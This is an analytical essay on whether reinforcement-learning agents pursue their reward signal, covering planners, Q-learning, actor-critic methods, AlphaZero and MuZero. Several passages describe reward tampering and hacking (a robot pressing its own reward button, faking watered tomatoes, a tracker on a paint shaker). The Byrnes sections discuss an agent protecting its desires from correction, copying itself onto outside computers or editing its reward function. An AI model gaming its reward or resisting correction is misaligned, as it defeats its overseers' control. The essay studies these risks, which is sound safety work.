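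Cohen also uses the video games against Turner. An agent that does well in many unfamiliar settings has to find out what produces reward and then do it, which Cohen calls deliberately optimising reward. Critics replied that people learn new games by drawing on what usually counts as success. Cohen answered that if reward measures success, the two descriptions are equivalent. That is true in a game where only success raises the score, but not for the robot, which can use the button presses as clues that trash belongs in the can without valuing the presses themselves.

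*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly warns that the computer storing a general-purpose agent's reward is part of the agent's environment, so an agent that can plan far ahead and has the means to act might plausibly tamper with it. The paper is right about access, but access gives the agent a reason to tamper only if its reward model puts a high value on the result.

### What a test would be worth

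The task model and the signal model make the same predictions until someone presses the button when no trash has been binned, or the robot bins trash and nobody presses the button. Until then, the models are equally accurate, so training for accuracy doesn't favour one over the other, and the planner could end up with either, much as Byrnes suggested. The robot might never encounter a case that distinguishes them unless it deliberately tests which model is right.

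Suppose the planner gives the signal model probability p and the task model the rest. It has N decisions left. Getting to the button and trying it uses up c of them, which for simplicity earn nothing. After that, it presses the button for 10 per decision if the signal model was right, or goes back to the trash for 1 per decision if it wasn't. If it never tests, it earns N. If it tests, it expects

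(N − c) × (10p + 1 − p) = (N − c) × (1 + 9p)

so testing pays when p is greater than c / (9(N − c)).

| Probability of signal model | Decisions left | Cost of test | Never test | Test | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.09 | Bin trash |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 | 107.9 | Test |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 100 | 87.2 | Bin trash |
| 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,068.2 | Test |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 999.9 | Bin trash |

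The robot leaves the button alone if it has little time left, if the test takes too much effort, or if it gives the signal model a very low probability. Testing becomes more worthwhile the more decisions the robot has left, so a robot with a thousand left will open a locked cupboard that isn't worth opening with only a hundred left. Cohen's argument looks sound for a long-lived planner that actually does this calculation.

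Many planners don't do this calculation. If the robot has only a task model and treats it as certain, it predicts a reward of 0 for pressing the button and has no reason to test that prediction. But if it keeps learning and bumps into the button by accident, its records will contain a reward with no trash binned, which only the signal model explains.

The calculation also counts whatever turns out to produce reward as a gain, but a planner need not score it that way. A commenter on Cohen's essay gives the example of a monk who suspects that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but declines to try them because they would change what he pursues. A robot that scores the test with its task model would also decline, for the same reason as Turner's floor-cleaning robot. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is part of a line of work on designs that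 score plans with the present reward model to remove the incentive to tamper.

### Experiments where signal and task come apart

Even a planner that maximises the signal may still do its task if tampering yields only limited reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) uses a gridworld where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earns reward for finishing and also whenever any of its three "needs", which can grow over time, falls. An extra action resets all three needs to zero. Because the second reward is the drop in need, the agent can never collect more of it in an episode than its starting need of 0.75, however often it uses the reset.

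Metoyer used value iteration to compute the best plan on a simplified 7-by-5 grid. The plan used the reset once or twice, depending on how fast the needs grew, and still reached the goal in 12 or 13 steps. This tampering added only 0.012 or 0.048 to the total reward, and the best plan left it out once each use carried a penalty above 0.035. The trash robot's button is more dangerous because there is no limit to the reward it gives, and pressing it takes time away from the trash.

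Agents trained with PPO solved the full-sized task in only 2 of 80 runs when the reset was available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. With the reset, their behaviour stayed close to random. They did not maximize reward, because solving the task would have earned them more. In a related set of runs, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset led the agents to solve the task every time. An easy source of reward can therefore stop policy-gradient agents from learning the task, whether or not they come to want reward.

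Metoyer's planner was given the signal as its objective. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) provides better evidence about what a learned reward model tracks. Its agents don't search when they act, but they use predicted reward to decide which experiences to learn from. When a reward differs enough from the prediction, the program trains one copy of the agent with the experience and another without it. It then simulates both copies and scores them with the current reward model and value function. If learning from the experience would lower the score, the program discards the experience.

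The tests covered seven tasks, each with a faulty source of reward and each run ten times. In one, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5, which leads ordinary learners to move the box down. Ordinary learners exploited the faults, while agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the agents with the check first needed some experience free of exploitation. In the box task, those without it did no better than ordinary learners, while 100 training steps of it were enough in some runs and 300 were enough in all ten.

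In a simpler variant that bears directly on the trash robot, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the practice stage and removed the check. The practice data could not separate the task from the faulty signal, yet agents trained on the frozen model's predictions matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In those cases, the model had extended the task rather than the signal to new situations. The model failed elsewhere. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent pushed its predicted reward far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. A planner that searches hard for high predictions would probably find such errors too.

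One of the seven tasks has the same problem as the photograph in front of the lens. The agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The check worked there only when the simulations tracked which tomatoes were actually wet. A planner with a good task model also needs a world model that tracks this, because if the world model only predicts what the camera will show, stepping into the bucket looks as good as watering.

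## Judging agents that choose by a learned value function

The planners described so far score a plan by adding up predicted rewards. A learned value function can also affect an agent's choices. Some programs use it only to train a policy, some use it directly to choose actions, and some use it to evaluate the final state of a simulated plan.

### Actor-critic training

An actor-critic program trains a policy, which it calls the actor, alongside a value function, the critic. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. The program compares this with what the critic expected:

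δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V is the critic's estimate, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for a little less with each step of delay. The result δ is the prediction error, which is positive when things went better than expected. The program then corrects both parts, with step sizes α and β:

- Actor: θ ← θ + α δ ∇log π(a | s)
- Critic: V(s) ← V(s) + β δ

The actor's update is REINFORCE with the prediction error in place of the run's total reward. Deleting the critic after training doesn't change how the agent acts, because it samples its actions from π alone. Turner's argument therefore applies to this agent. PPO normally works this way.

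The critic affects which habits training strengthens. Suppose the trash robot steps toward the cupboard that holds its reward button. The step earns no reward, but the critic, generalising from other parts of the building, assigns 5 to the old position and 8 to the new one. With a discount of 0.99, the error is 0 + 7.92 − 5 = 2.92, so training still makes the step more likely. In this way, the critic's mistakes can become the actor's habits, at least until real rewards correct them. But the program still gives credit only to actions that the robot took.

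Finding a critic in the training code isn't enough to tell how the agent chooses actions. A developer could keep the critic after training and use it to choose among several actions proposed by the actor. The choice would then depend on predicted reward, as it does when developers generate many answers with a language model and return the one that scores highest.

### Q-learning

Q-learning does without a separate policy. The agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. When it acts, it takes the action with the highest estimate. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give the correction that follows each step:

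Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, b) over all actions b) ]

The new estimate mixes the old one with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next.

The agent's value estimates are forecasts of reward, but they summarize past experience, and the agent only looks them up. Watkins and Dayan present this lack of look-ahead as an advantage because the agent can learn to act well without building a map of its world.

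If binning trash earns the trash robot 1 at every decision and the discount is 0.99, binning for ever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Suppose the robot's estimate for binning has reached 100, while its estimate for the untried button is still at its starting value of 0. The program corrects Q only for actions that the robot itself takes, so the robot can watch a person press the button a thousand times without that estimate changing, whereas a planner with the signal model might need to watch only once to change its estimate.

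Most Q-learning programs make the agent act at random occasionally, so the robot will eventually press the button. With a step size of 0.1, the first press raises the button's estimated value from 0 to 0.1 × (10 + 0.99 × 100) = 10.9. The estimate passes 100 on the 24th press, which takes about 4,800 decisions if random presses come once in 200. The robot then chooses the button whenever it isn't acting at random, and the estimate climbs toward 1,000.

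If the programmer had set the starting value for pressing the button to 200, the robot would have pressed it at its first decision. Some programmers do set starting values high to encourage exploration. A neural network has no separate starting value for each action, so its estimate for an untried button depends on how it generalises from its training.

Turner's point about credit therefore holds only partly for Q-learning. An action the robot has never taken has earned no credit, but the learned value function may still rate it highly. The argument that an agent will protect its existing goals doesn't apply at all, because a plain Q-learner can't foresee that pressing the button would change what it pursues. It finds the button more slowly than a signal planner would, but once it has, nothing stops it from pressing until further trial and error lowers the estimated value of doing so.

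Q-learning doesn't exactly fit either of Turner's two categories, since it is not a policy-gradient method and does no search. It is closer to the policy-gradient category for actions the agent has hardly tried, but may differ little in practice from a reward-maximising planner for actions the agent has tried often.

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate what that action is worth. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate will be 1 in three cases out of four, so on average the agent thinks its best action is worth 0.5. With ten such actions, the average is almost 1. Barber (2023) explains in *Smoothed Q-learning* that these overestimates can make the agent spend too long in unhelpful states. Barber's method replaces the maximum in the update with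 an average and still converges to the optimal solution. Until the errors wear off, an ordinary Q-learner chooses actions partly for reward that it wrongly expects.

### Planning with a value estimate at the end

A planner can't simulate the future for ever. It usually stops after some number of steps, H, called the horizon, and lets the value function estimate the rest. AlphaZero relies on a learned value in this way. The general formula is:

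score = r̂(s₁, a₁) + γ r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + γ^(H−1) r̂(s_H, a_H) + γ^H V(s_(H+1))

Suppose a plan earns a reward of 1 at every step forever and both learned parts are accurate. The total is again 100. Predicted rewards up to the horizon H contribute 100 × (1 − 0.99^H), and the value function contributes the remaining 100 × 0.99^H.

| Horizon (steps) | From predicted rewards | From the value function | Value function's share |
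|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 99% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 95.1 | 95% |
| 20 | 18.2 | 81.8 | 82% |
| 100 | 63.4 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.7% |

The two parts contribute equally to the score at a horizon of about 69 steps. The discount matters as much as the horizon. With a discount of 0.999, the value function still contributes 90% of the score at a 100-step horizon.

These are shares of a plan's score, but the agent's choice depends on the differences between plans' scores. If the value function rates every plan's final state equally, it adds the same amount to each score, and predicted reward determines the choice even at a horizon of one step.

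The value function can also outweigh a strong prediction of reward. Suppose the robot's reward model predicts 10 for each button press, but its value function was trained only on time spent binning trash and rates the spot beside the button at 0. With a 5-step horizon, pressing scores 49 and binning scores 100, so the robot bins the trash. With a 100-step horizon, pressing scores 634 and binning still scores 100, so the robot presses the button. The switch happens when the horizon increases from 10 steps to 11.

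This partly supports Turner's suggestion that the key factor is the fraction of computation spent on run-time search, but the amount of search alone didn't determine the outcome. The outcome also depended on having a reward model that predicted the signal and a value function that did not reflect it. If the value function had learned to assign a high value to pressing the button, the robot would have pressed it at any horizon.

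### Byrnes's agent and the demon that edits it

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay Turner quoted in 2022, Steven Byrnes argues that planners of this kind generally don't aim at reward. He describes an agent that learns a world model, a reward model and a value function, then takes the actions that look best according to those models. The agent can't check a plan against the true reward function while considering it, and learns the actual reward only after acting.

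Byrnes compares this agent to two characters. DEDRA makes plans to get what she desires, but begins with no desires. A little demon can reach into her head and edit them. If DEDRA rated something's desirability at 10 points and its reward turns out to be −5, the demon adjusts her desires to narrow the gap. It doesn't understand the world or what her desires mean, so it follows crude rules, such as changing how desirable she finds whatever she is thinking about at that moment. In the program, DEDRA's desires are the reward model and value function, and the demon is the learning rule that corrects them.

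DEDRA and the demon together form a reward-maximising system, but DEDRA does all the planning, and she plans by her present desires. Byrnes concludes that a planner is generally trying to do something, but generally not trying to maximise the reward signal. Mikulik's separation of utility from reward would then hold even where programmers wrote the planning into the code, the case in which Turner had conceded the point.

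Byrnes finds the clearest evidence in human behavior. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would produce a lot of reward, but they reject the plan because their learned values rate it badly. An alcoholic may go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing the reward function to agree with their values. Other people do try the drug, so the example shows that a planner can follow its values over a reward it knows about, but not how often it will.

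The essay on desires also distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, where it wants nothing else. Byrnes expects the weak kind, because the demon will sometimes catch DEDRA thinking about reward and sometimes about food or friendship, and will make all of them more desirable. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner similarly expected generally intelligent agents to have secondary, relatively weak values around reward.

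An agent with a weak drive for reward need not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. If it values a clean floor at 80 and a pulse of reward at 20, it will clean the floor without reward rather than take the reward and leave the floor dirty. But it would leave the floor dirty for five or more pulses if their values add up. The amount of reward the agent can get by tampering therefore matters even when the drive is weak. Byrnes suggests that making the agent conservative might prevent catastrophe in such cases, and that researchers might find the concept of the reward signal inside the world model and fix its desirability at neutral.

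The account can't show that a given planner is safe, because DEDRA may have come to desire the signal itself. A value function trained by a demon can rate button presses highly, just as a reward model can. Byrnes accepts this and calls it unwise to control a robot with a literal reward button, but claims only that the robot might or might not want to grab it.

### Why candy may get the credit before the signal does

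Byrnes gives some reasons to expect learned values to settle on ordinary things ahead of the reward signal. The most interesting is "Finders Keepers". A child learns early that eating candy brings reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. Knowing this doesn't make the signals desirable, because learned values change only when there is a prediction error, and the child already correctly predicts the reward from candy.

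For example, suppose eating candy always brings a reward of 10. The learner predicts reward by adding up the credit of whatever it has in mind, and after each experience it corrects that credit by half the prediction error.

| Experience | Predicted | Received | Error | Candy's credit afterwards | Signal's credit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candy | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Second candy | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |
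| Candy, after many repetitions | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Candy, with the signal now in mind | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Signal alone, without candy | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

In the fourth row the child knows about the signal, but the correction is zero, so the signal gets no credit. If the child had thought of both from the beginning and the two had shared each correction equally, each would have ended with 5. Psychologists call the effect blocking and have studied it in animals.

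The last row of the table is the weak point. The first time the signal fires without candy, the error returns and the signal gains credit. If the child later finds candy that fires no signal and brings no reward, candy starts to lose its credit. If both kinds of experience keep recurring, the signal eventually holds all 10 points and candy none. The equivalent for the trash robot is pressing the button when nobody has binned any trash. That event would also distinguish the task model from the signal model, so trainers who prevent it protect the robot in two ways. If it happens regularly, the protection probably won't last long.

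Timing may help too, because if credit goes mainly to what came just before the prediction error, the reward signal is unlikely to receive it. Byrnes also thinks there may be a built-in preference for crediting simple sensory features, such as a taste, over abstract ideas, such as a reward signal. Byrnes bases this on the anatomy of the brain, but admits to being confused about how it works there. An engineer building an artificial agent could leave this preference out.

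### Whether learned values converge to reward

A natural reply to Byrnes is that if learning continues for long enough, the learned values will equal the true expected reward, so an agent that pursues those values will also be pursuing expected reward.

Watkins and Dayan proved a theorem of this kind for Q-learning. It guarantees, with probability 1, that the estimates approach the values of the best possible policy, provided that:

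- the world has a finite number of states and actions, and the chance of each next state and the average reward depend only on the present state and action;
- the rewards have a fixed upper and lower limit;
- the agent keeps its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each action in each state;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely many times;
- for each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.

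Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum grows without limit, so an estimate can move as far as it needs to, and their squares add up to about 0.64, which is small enough for random noise to die out. A constant step size of 0.1 fails because the latest few rewards keep shifting the estimate indefinitely.

Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many trials of every action in every state may be a strong condition, but note that no method could guarantee finding the best policy with fewer when outcomes are partly random. They also mention an earlier result by Watkins that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly if it doesn't store its values in a table. Modern agents use neural networks instead, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover them even if they explore forever.

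A set of lecture notes, also titled *Q-Learning*, requires that an exploring agent's behaviour settle into a long-run pattern in which it keeps trying every action in every state. The agent must therefore always be able to return to states it has left. For example, a robot that falls down the stairs and breaks can't try the remaining actions in the kitchen. Watkins and Dayan avoid the need to return by letting each recorded step begin in any state, regardless of where the last one ended. A programmer can arrange this in a simulator but not in a real house.

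Turner's example of value iteration sending an agent across the world for a drug concerns the same kind of guarantee. The drug's reward must be enormous to justify the trip. If the journey takes 1,000 steps, the discount factor is 0.99 and staying at home earns a reward of 1 per step, a single dose must be worth about 2.3 million.

Turner's reply, that real agents leave most things untried, suits Q-learning better than planning. Value iteration calculates from rewards and transitions that someone has supplied or the agent has already learned, and it doesn't explore. A planner whose reward model predicts 2.3 million for a drug it has only read about could pass that number back through its world model and leave for the airport. The planner would act on that prediction even if it were wrong. For planners, limited exploration is a protection only to the extent that it keeps the reward model from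 predicting a high reward.

Byrnes answered the convergence argument in an online exchange about Turner's essay. He expected advanced agents to have far too many possible actions to try them all, to act in surroundings that keep changing, and to be unable to undo many of their actions.

Shrinking step sizes make an agent slow to adapt when the world changes. Under the schedule above, an estimate based on 1,000 experiences moves by about a thousandth of the error at the next one. If the reward for an action then drops from 10 to 0, the agent must try it roughly another thousand times before its estimate falls to 5. A constant step size of 0.1 takes only seven tries, but it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so programmers who want an agent to keep up with changes have to give up the theorem's guarantee.

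Ordinarily, a planner that overrates a new plan carries it out, gets less reward than expected and corrects its estimate. If the plan is irreversible, that correction comes too late. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* gives two examples, a plan to copy the agent onto outside computers and a plan to edit its reward function. In both, the harm is done before the reward comes in, and an agent that has edited its reward function may never receive the correction. The agent's choice in such cases depends on the value estimates it already had, however accurate they would eventually have become.

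Learned values may still end up close to reward. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes the learning process as making an agent's desires match the reward function ever more closely, including its errors and loopholes, and sums up the tendency as "The river wants to flow into the sea." The earlier essay about DEDRA emphasized that planners needn't want reward, while this one emphasizes that more learning tends, other things equal, to bring them nearer to wanting whatever the reward function scores highly. The two positions are consistent, because an agent's values can differ from reward at a given time even as learning moves them closer to it.

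Developers could try to halt the process by switching off updates to the agent's desires while it keeps learning about the world. Byrnes thinks doing this at a fixed time is too crude. Stopping early creates a different danger, because the agent keeps whatever desires it has at that point and must somehow extend them to ideas and situations it didn't know about when it formed them.

The agent may also halt the process. Byrnes has never smoked, to avoid becoming addicted, and calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An artificial agent that understood its own training could avoid situations that would change its desires, or it could alter its own learning rate. Byrnes considers this a very strong default for agents that care about the distant future, but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older. The same methods would work equally well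 for protecting bad desires from correction.

A value-guided planner differs from a Q-learner because it has the same foresight that Turner relied on for the floor-cleaning robot. Both agents' values drift toward reward as they gain experience, but only the planner can predict the drift. Whether it resists depends on what it values when it first becomes able to resist.

### The proposal by Silver and Sutton

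In 2025 the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton published a draft chapter called *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect a new generation of agents to learn mostly from their own experience rather than from human data. To let users direct such an agent, they suggest using a neural network as the reward function. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the network might calculate reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then adjust how the network combines these measurements.

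Byrnes agrees that powerful agents may work this way, but objects to the claim that users could steer them reliably. (Byrnes calls these agents "actor-critic", but means planners that consult the critic while choosing, unlike the agents whose critic a programmer can delete.) One objection is that an agent could exploit loopholes in its reward function. An agent that pursued recorded steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise without end. Silver has suggested in a podcast that signs of human distress would lead the system to change course. Byrnes answers that an agent could also raise its score by forcing people to give happier signals. Using feedback to weight a hundred measurements doesn't help if every possible weighting has such loopholes.

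The other objection is that the planner would judge its plans by the learned critic, which will differ from the reward function in unfamiliar situations. Inventive plans are unfamiliar, and those that can't be undone leave no time to correct a misjudgment.

The two objections describe agents at different stages of learning. In the first, the planner chooses the paint shaker only if it has learned values that track recorded steps closely enough to favour them over the user's fitness. In the second, the learned values don't yet match the reward function and favour something else. Byrnes allows that the two kinds of error could in theory cancel out, but sees no reason to expect it.

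An agent's good behaviour so far also would not show which stage it had reached. Byrnes expects developers to keep finding and fixing faults by changing the reward or the training environment, with impressive results, until an agent plans well enough to anticipate the fixes and work around them. Making the reward short-term, so that the agent cares only about the user's fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger, but it would give up the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton want from such agents.

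## Judging tree search with learned evaluators: AlphaZero and MuZero

Silver is also a lead author of the papers on AlphaZero, the program Turner and Gwern disagree about. AlphaZero is an explicit planner because it chooses each move by comparing the predicted consequences of its options. But it rarely searches to the end of a game, and most of the scores it compares come from a learned value function. This puts it between the agents Turner's argument covers and the ones he conceded it doesn't.

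### How AlphaZero chooses a move

For any board position, AlphaZero's single neural network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, and a value, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program also has the rules of the game, so it can compute exactly which position each move leads to.

Before each move, the program runs many simulations and builds a tree of possible continuations. For every move a from a position s in the tree, it keeps three numbers. The prior P(s, a) is the policy's probability for the move, the visit count N(s, a) is how many simulations have tried it, and Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the steps for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go:

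1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows whichever move has the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), and repeats this until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. U is an exploration bonus: U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a)). It favours moves that the policy rates as likely and that few simulations have tried.

2. Expansion. The program adds the new position to the tree.

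3. Evaluation. The network supplies the position's value and the priors for the moves that follow. If the game is over, the program uses the true result under the rules instead.

4. Backup. The program goes back along the path, adds one to each visit count and includes the new value in each average. A good value for one player counts as a bad one for the other.

After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. In the opening of a training game, it instead picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, for variety. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds.

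The exploration bonus lets the learned policy strongly influence which moves the search examines. Suppose the best move so far has an average value of 0.5, and the policy gives another move a prior of one in 10,000. An untried move starts with a Q of 0, so the program won't try this one until its bonus reaches about 0.5. If c is 1, that takes 25 million simulations. During training, the program adds random noise to the priors at the current position to give every move there some chance of being tried, but it doesn't add noise deeper in the tree.

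### How the search trains the network

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. For each position, the program recorded the search's final probabilities π, based on the visit counts, and the eventual result z, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the network's value v toward the real result. The second moves its policy p toward the moves that the search favoured. The search usually picks better moves than the bare policy, so copying it improves the policy, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger.

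AlphaZero's reward trains the value function and enters the search wherever a simulation reaches the end of a game, rather than scaling the policy's updates as in the policy-gradient loop. The policy learns from visit counts, so training can strengthen a move that the program has simulated but never played. Turner's premise that training gives credit only to behaviour that occurred therefore fails for AlphaZero, regardless of what its search optimizes.

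### MuZero and its learned rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept the search and replaced the rules with a learned world model. In MuZero, one function turns observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third function gives a policy and a value for each hidden state. To train all three together, the program runs its model five steps forward along real experience and corrects the predicted rewards, values and policies. The hidden states don't have to resemble the board or the screen.

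MuZero scores each simulated line of play by adding the discounted rewards it predicts along the line to a discounted value estimate for the final state. On Atari games, it ran 50 simulations per decision with a discount of 0.997. Each simulation adds one state to the tree, so no line can be longer than 50 steps. For a plan that earns the same reward at every step, the value function would supply at least 86% of the score. Replacing the reward predictor without retraining the value function might therefore change MuZero's choices only slightly, whereas it could completely change the choices of a pure planner.

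AlphaZero and MuZero also handle the end of a game differently. When AlphaZero's search reaches a final position, it stops there and uses the true result. MuZero's search uses the network's value even for final positions and can continue past them, so every evaluation in it is learned.

It is easier to tell what AlphaZero's reward tracks than what MuZero's does. AlphaZero's search can simulate only a board game, where only the result earns reward, so it has no signal to tamper with. By Turner's definition it isn't a reward optimizer, for the same reason that backward induction on a small board game isn't one. MuZero learns to predict the reward it actually received. If a trash robot built this way had pressed its own button during training, it could learn to predict a reward of 10 for doing so. Its reward model would also be hard to inspect, because its hidden states need to represent the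 trash only as far as this helps to predict rewards, values and policies.

### What Turner and Gwern disagree about

Turner holds that AlphaZero as a whole does not optimize for reward. Training produces an evaluator of positions, and search finds moves that the evaluator scores highly. Those scores could reflect anything that accompanied reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger.

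Gwern replies that the network is only a cache, which speeds up the search by storing answers it would otherwise have to work out again, without changing what it computes. With enough simulations, the tree would contain the whole game, every line of play would end in a true result, and the network's mistakes would no longer affect the choice of move. Gwern also points out that Go programs give up territory when they are ahead to make a narrow win safer, and take big risks when they are behind, because the search passes wins and losses back up the tree and ignores the margin.

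The evidence about territory supports Gwern's argument less than it might seem. Go programs before AlphaGo evaluated positions by playing them out to the end and scoring the result, which is search on explicit reward, a case Turner has already conceded. AlphaZero's value function was trained to predict who wins, so it ignores the margin too. A program that used it without searching would give up territory just as readily.

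Part of the dispute is about the word "reward". In Go, a win always brings reward and nothing else does, so a program that aims at winning would play the same moves as one that aims at reward. Turner counts winning as a correlate of reward, while Gwern treats it as the reward itself. These descriptions would imply different behavior only if AlphaZero could get reward without winning. The disagreement is real for other correlates, such as captured stones, because pursuing those can lose games.

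AlphaGo Zero's early games support both sides. After three hours of training, the program focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones would survive. The early games already used 1,600 simulations per move, so search alone had not removed the greed. Further training removed it, as Gwern would expect, because training kept correcting the network toward the actual results of games.

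### Two moves and two depths of search

A small example shows where each of them is right. Here, one move means a turn by each player. The network assigns a value of 0.8 to the position after move A and 0.3 to the position after move B. But A is a mistake because it lets the opponent force a win on the third move.

| Search | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move deep | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |
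| Three moves deep | −1 | 0.3 | B |

In the one-move search, the learned evaluator determines the move and its error loses the game, which is what Turner describes. The three-move search reaches the end of the game, so it uses the true result instead of the network's estimate, which is what Gwern describes. If the loss came on the thirtieth move instead, both searches would choose A. Unlimited search is guaranteed to remove the errors, but that guarantee can't be used to predict which errors a given search will reach.

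The idea of the network as a cache fails at the same point. An ordinary cache returns only correct answers computed earlier, whereas AlphaZero's network also gives values for positions that no search has examined, and some of those values are wrong.

For MuZero, Gwern's argument is weaker still. If MuZero's network wrongly valued the final, lost position at 0.8, a search of any depth would choose A. Training should teach the network the right value for endings like those it has seen. But with unlimited search, MuZero would converge on the best play according to its own model, which may not be the best play in the game.

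Monte Carlo tree search can also find a loss and still play into it, because it averages results and then picks the move with the most visits. Suppose the first 100 simulations through A return 0.8, and every later one reaches the loss and returns −1. If we leave out the exploration bonus, A's average falls below B's 0.3 after 39 of these losses. The program then switches to B, but B needs 140 visits to overtake A's 139. A program that stopped after 200 simulations would have reached the loss 39 times and would still play A.

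### Measuring the share of run-time search

Turner proposes judging a system by how much run-time search contributes, but he words this test in two ways that give different answers for AlphaZero. The first wording is about the share of computation. With 1,600 simulations, AlphaGo Zero evaluates up to 1,600 positions to choose a move, while its network alone would evaluate one, so almost all of the computation is search. The second is about whether most of the optimization comes from search on explicit reward. In the opening of a Go game, simulations almost never reach the end, where the reward is given, but many do late in the game. By that standard, the exception could cover the program in the endgame but not in the opening.

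Playing strength is easier to measure. Silver and colleagues rated the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale when it searched for five seconds per move. Its bare network, which played the move with the highest probability without searching, rated 3,055. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games, so at 2,130 points the bare network would almost never win. The bare network's rating was still close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion.

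These ratings show that search mattered enormously in Go, but we can't use them to calculate what share of the program's skill came from search. Elo has no natural zero, so dividing 2,130 by 5,185 would be meaningless. The bare network's skill also came from search, because it was trained to copy the results of searches.

AlphaZero's learned policy and value function more than made up for searching far fewer positions than an ordinary chess program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, played AlphaZero against Stockfish, then a champion program that combined very fast search with an evaluation function written by experts. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. In 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

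Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the uses of search in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the puzzle game Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. Each version used full search for some purposes and not for others. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0% and full MuZero got 100%.

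| Where MuZero used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead in learning) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions when tested | 100% |

Search added almost 44 points when used during training but fewer than 10 when used during testing. Agents gained strongly from search at test time only in 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which a simulated two-jointed arm has to swing itself upright. Giving the other agents more time to search didn't help much either. With 625 simulations per decision, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Replacing the learned world model with a perfect simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points.

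Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar contrast between games. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for up to 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy. They suggest that the policy had learned to reproduce the benefits of search by the end of training.

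Turner's criterion can therefore classify, at most, an agent doing a particular task with a particular amount of search, rather than an algorithm. MuZero is close to a trained policy when it plays Ms. Pacman, but much closer to a planner when it plays Go.

Average scores are also a poor guide to whether an agent might do something drastic, because search could leave 99 decisions out of 100 unchanged and reverse the one that mattered. It would be more informative to record how often search changes the policy's first choice, and whether a true result, a predicted reward or a learned value caused the change.

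### Where MuZero's search goes wrong

A search scored by learned values can do worse than no search. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations let the program look one step ahead along each action and take the one with the highest value. It did much worse than the policy without search. The value function seems to have made its largest errors on actions that the policy rarely took, and a search that tried every action kept finding actions whose estimated values were too high.

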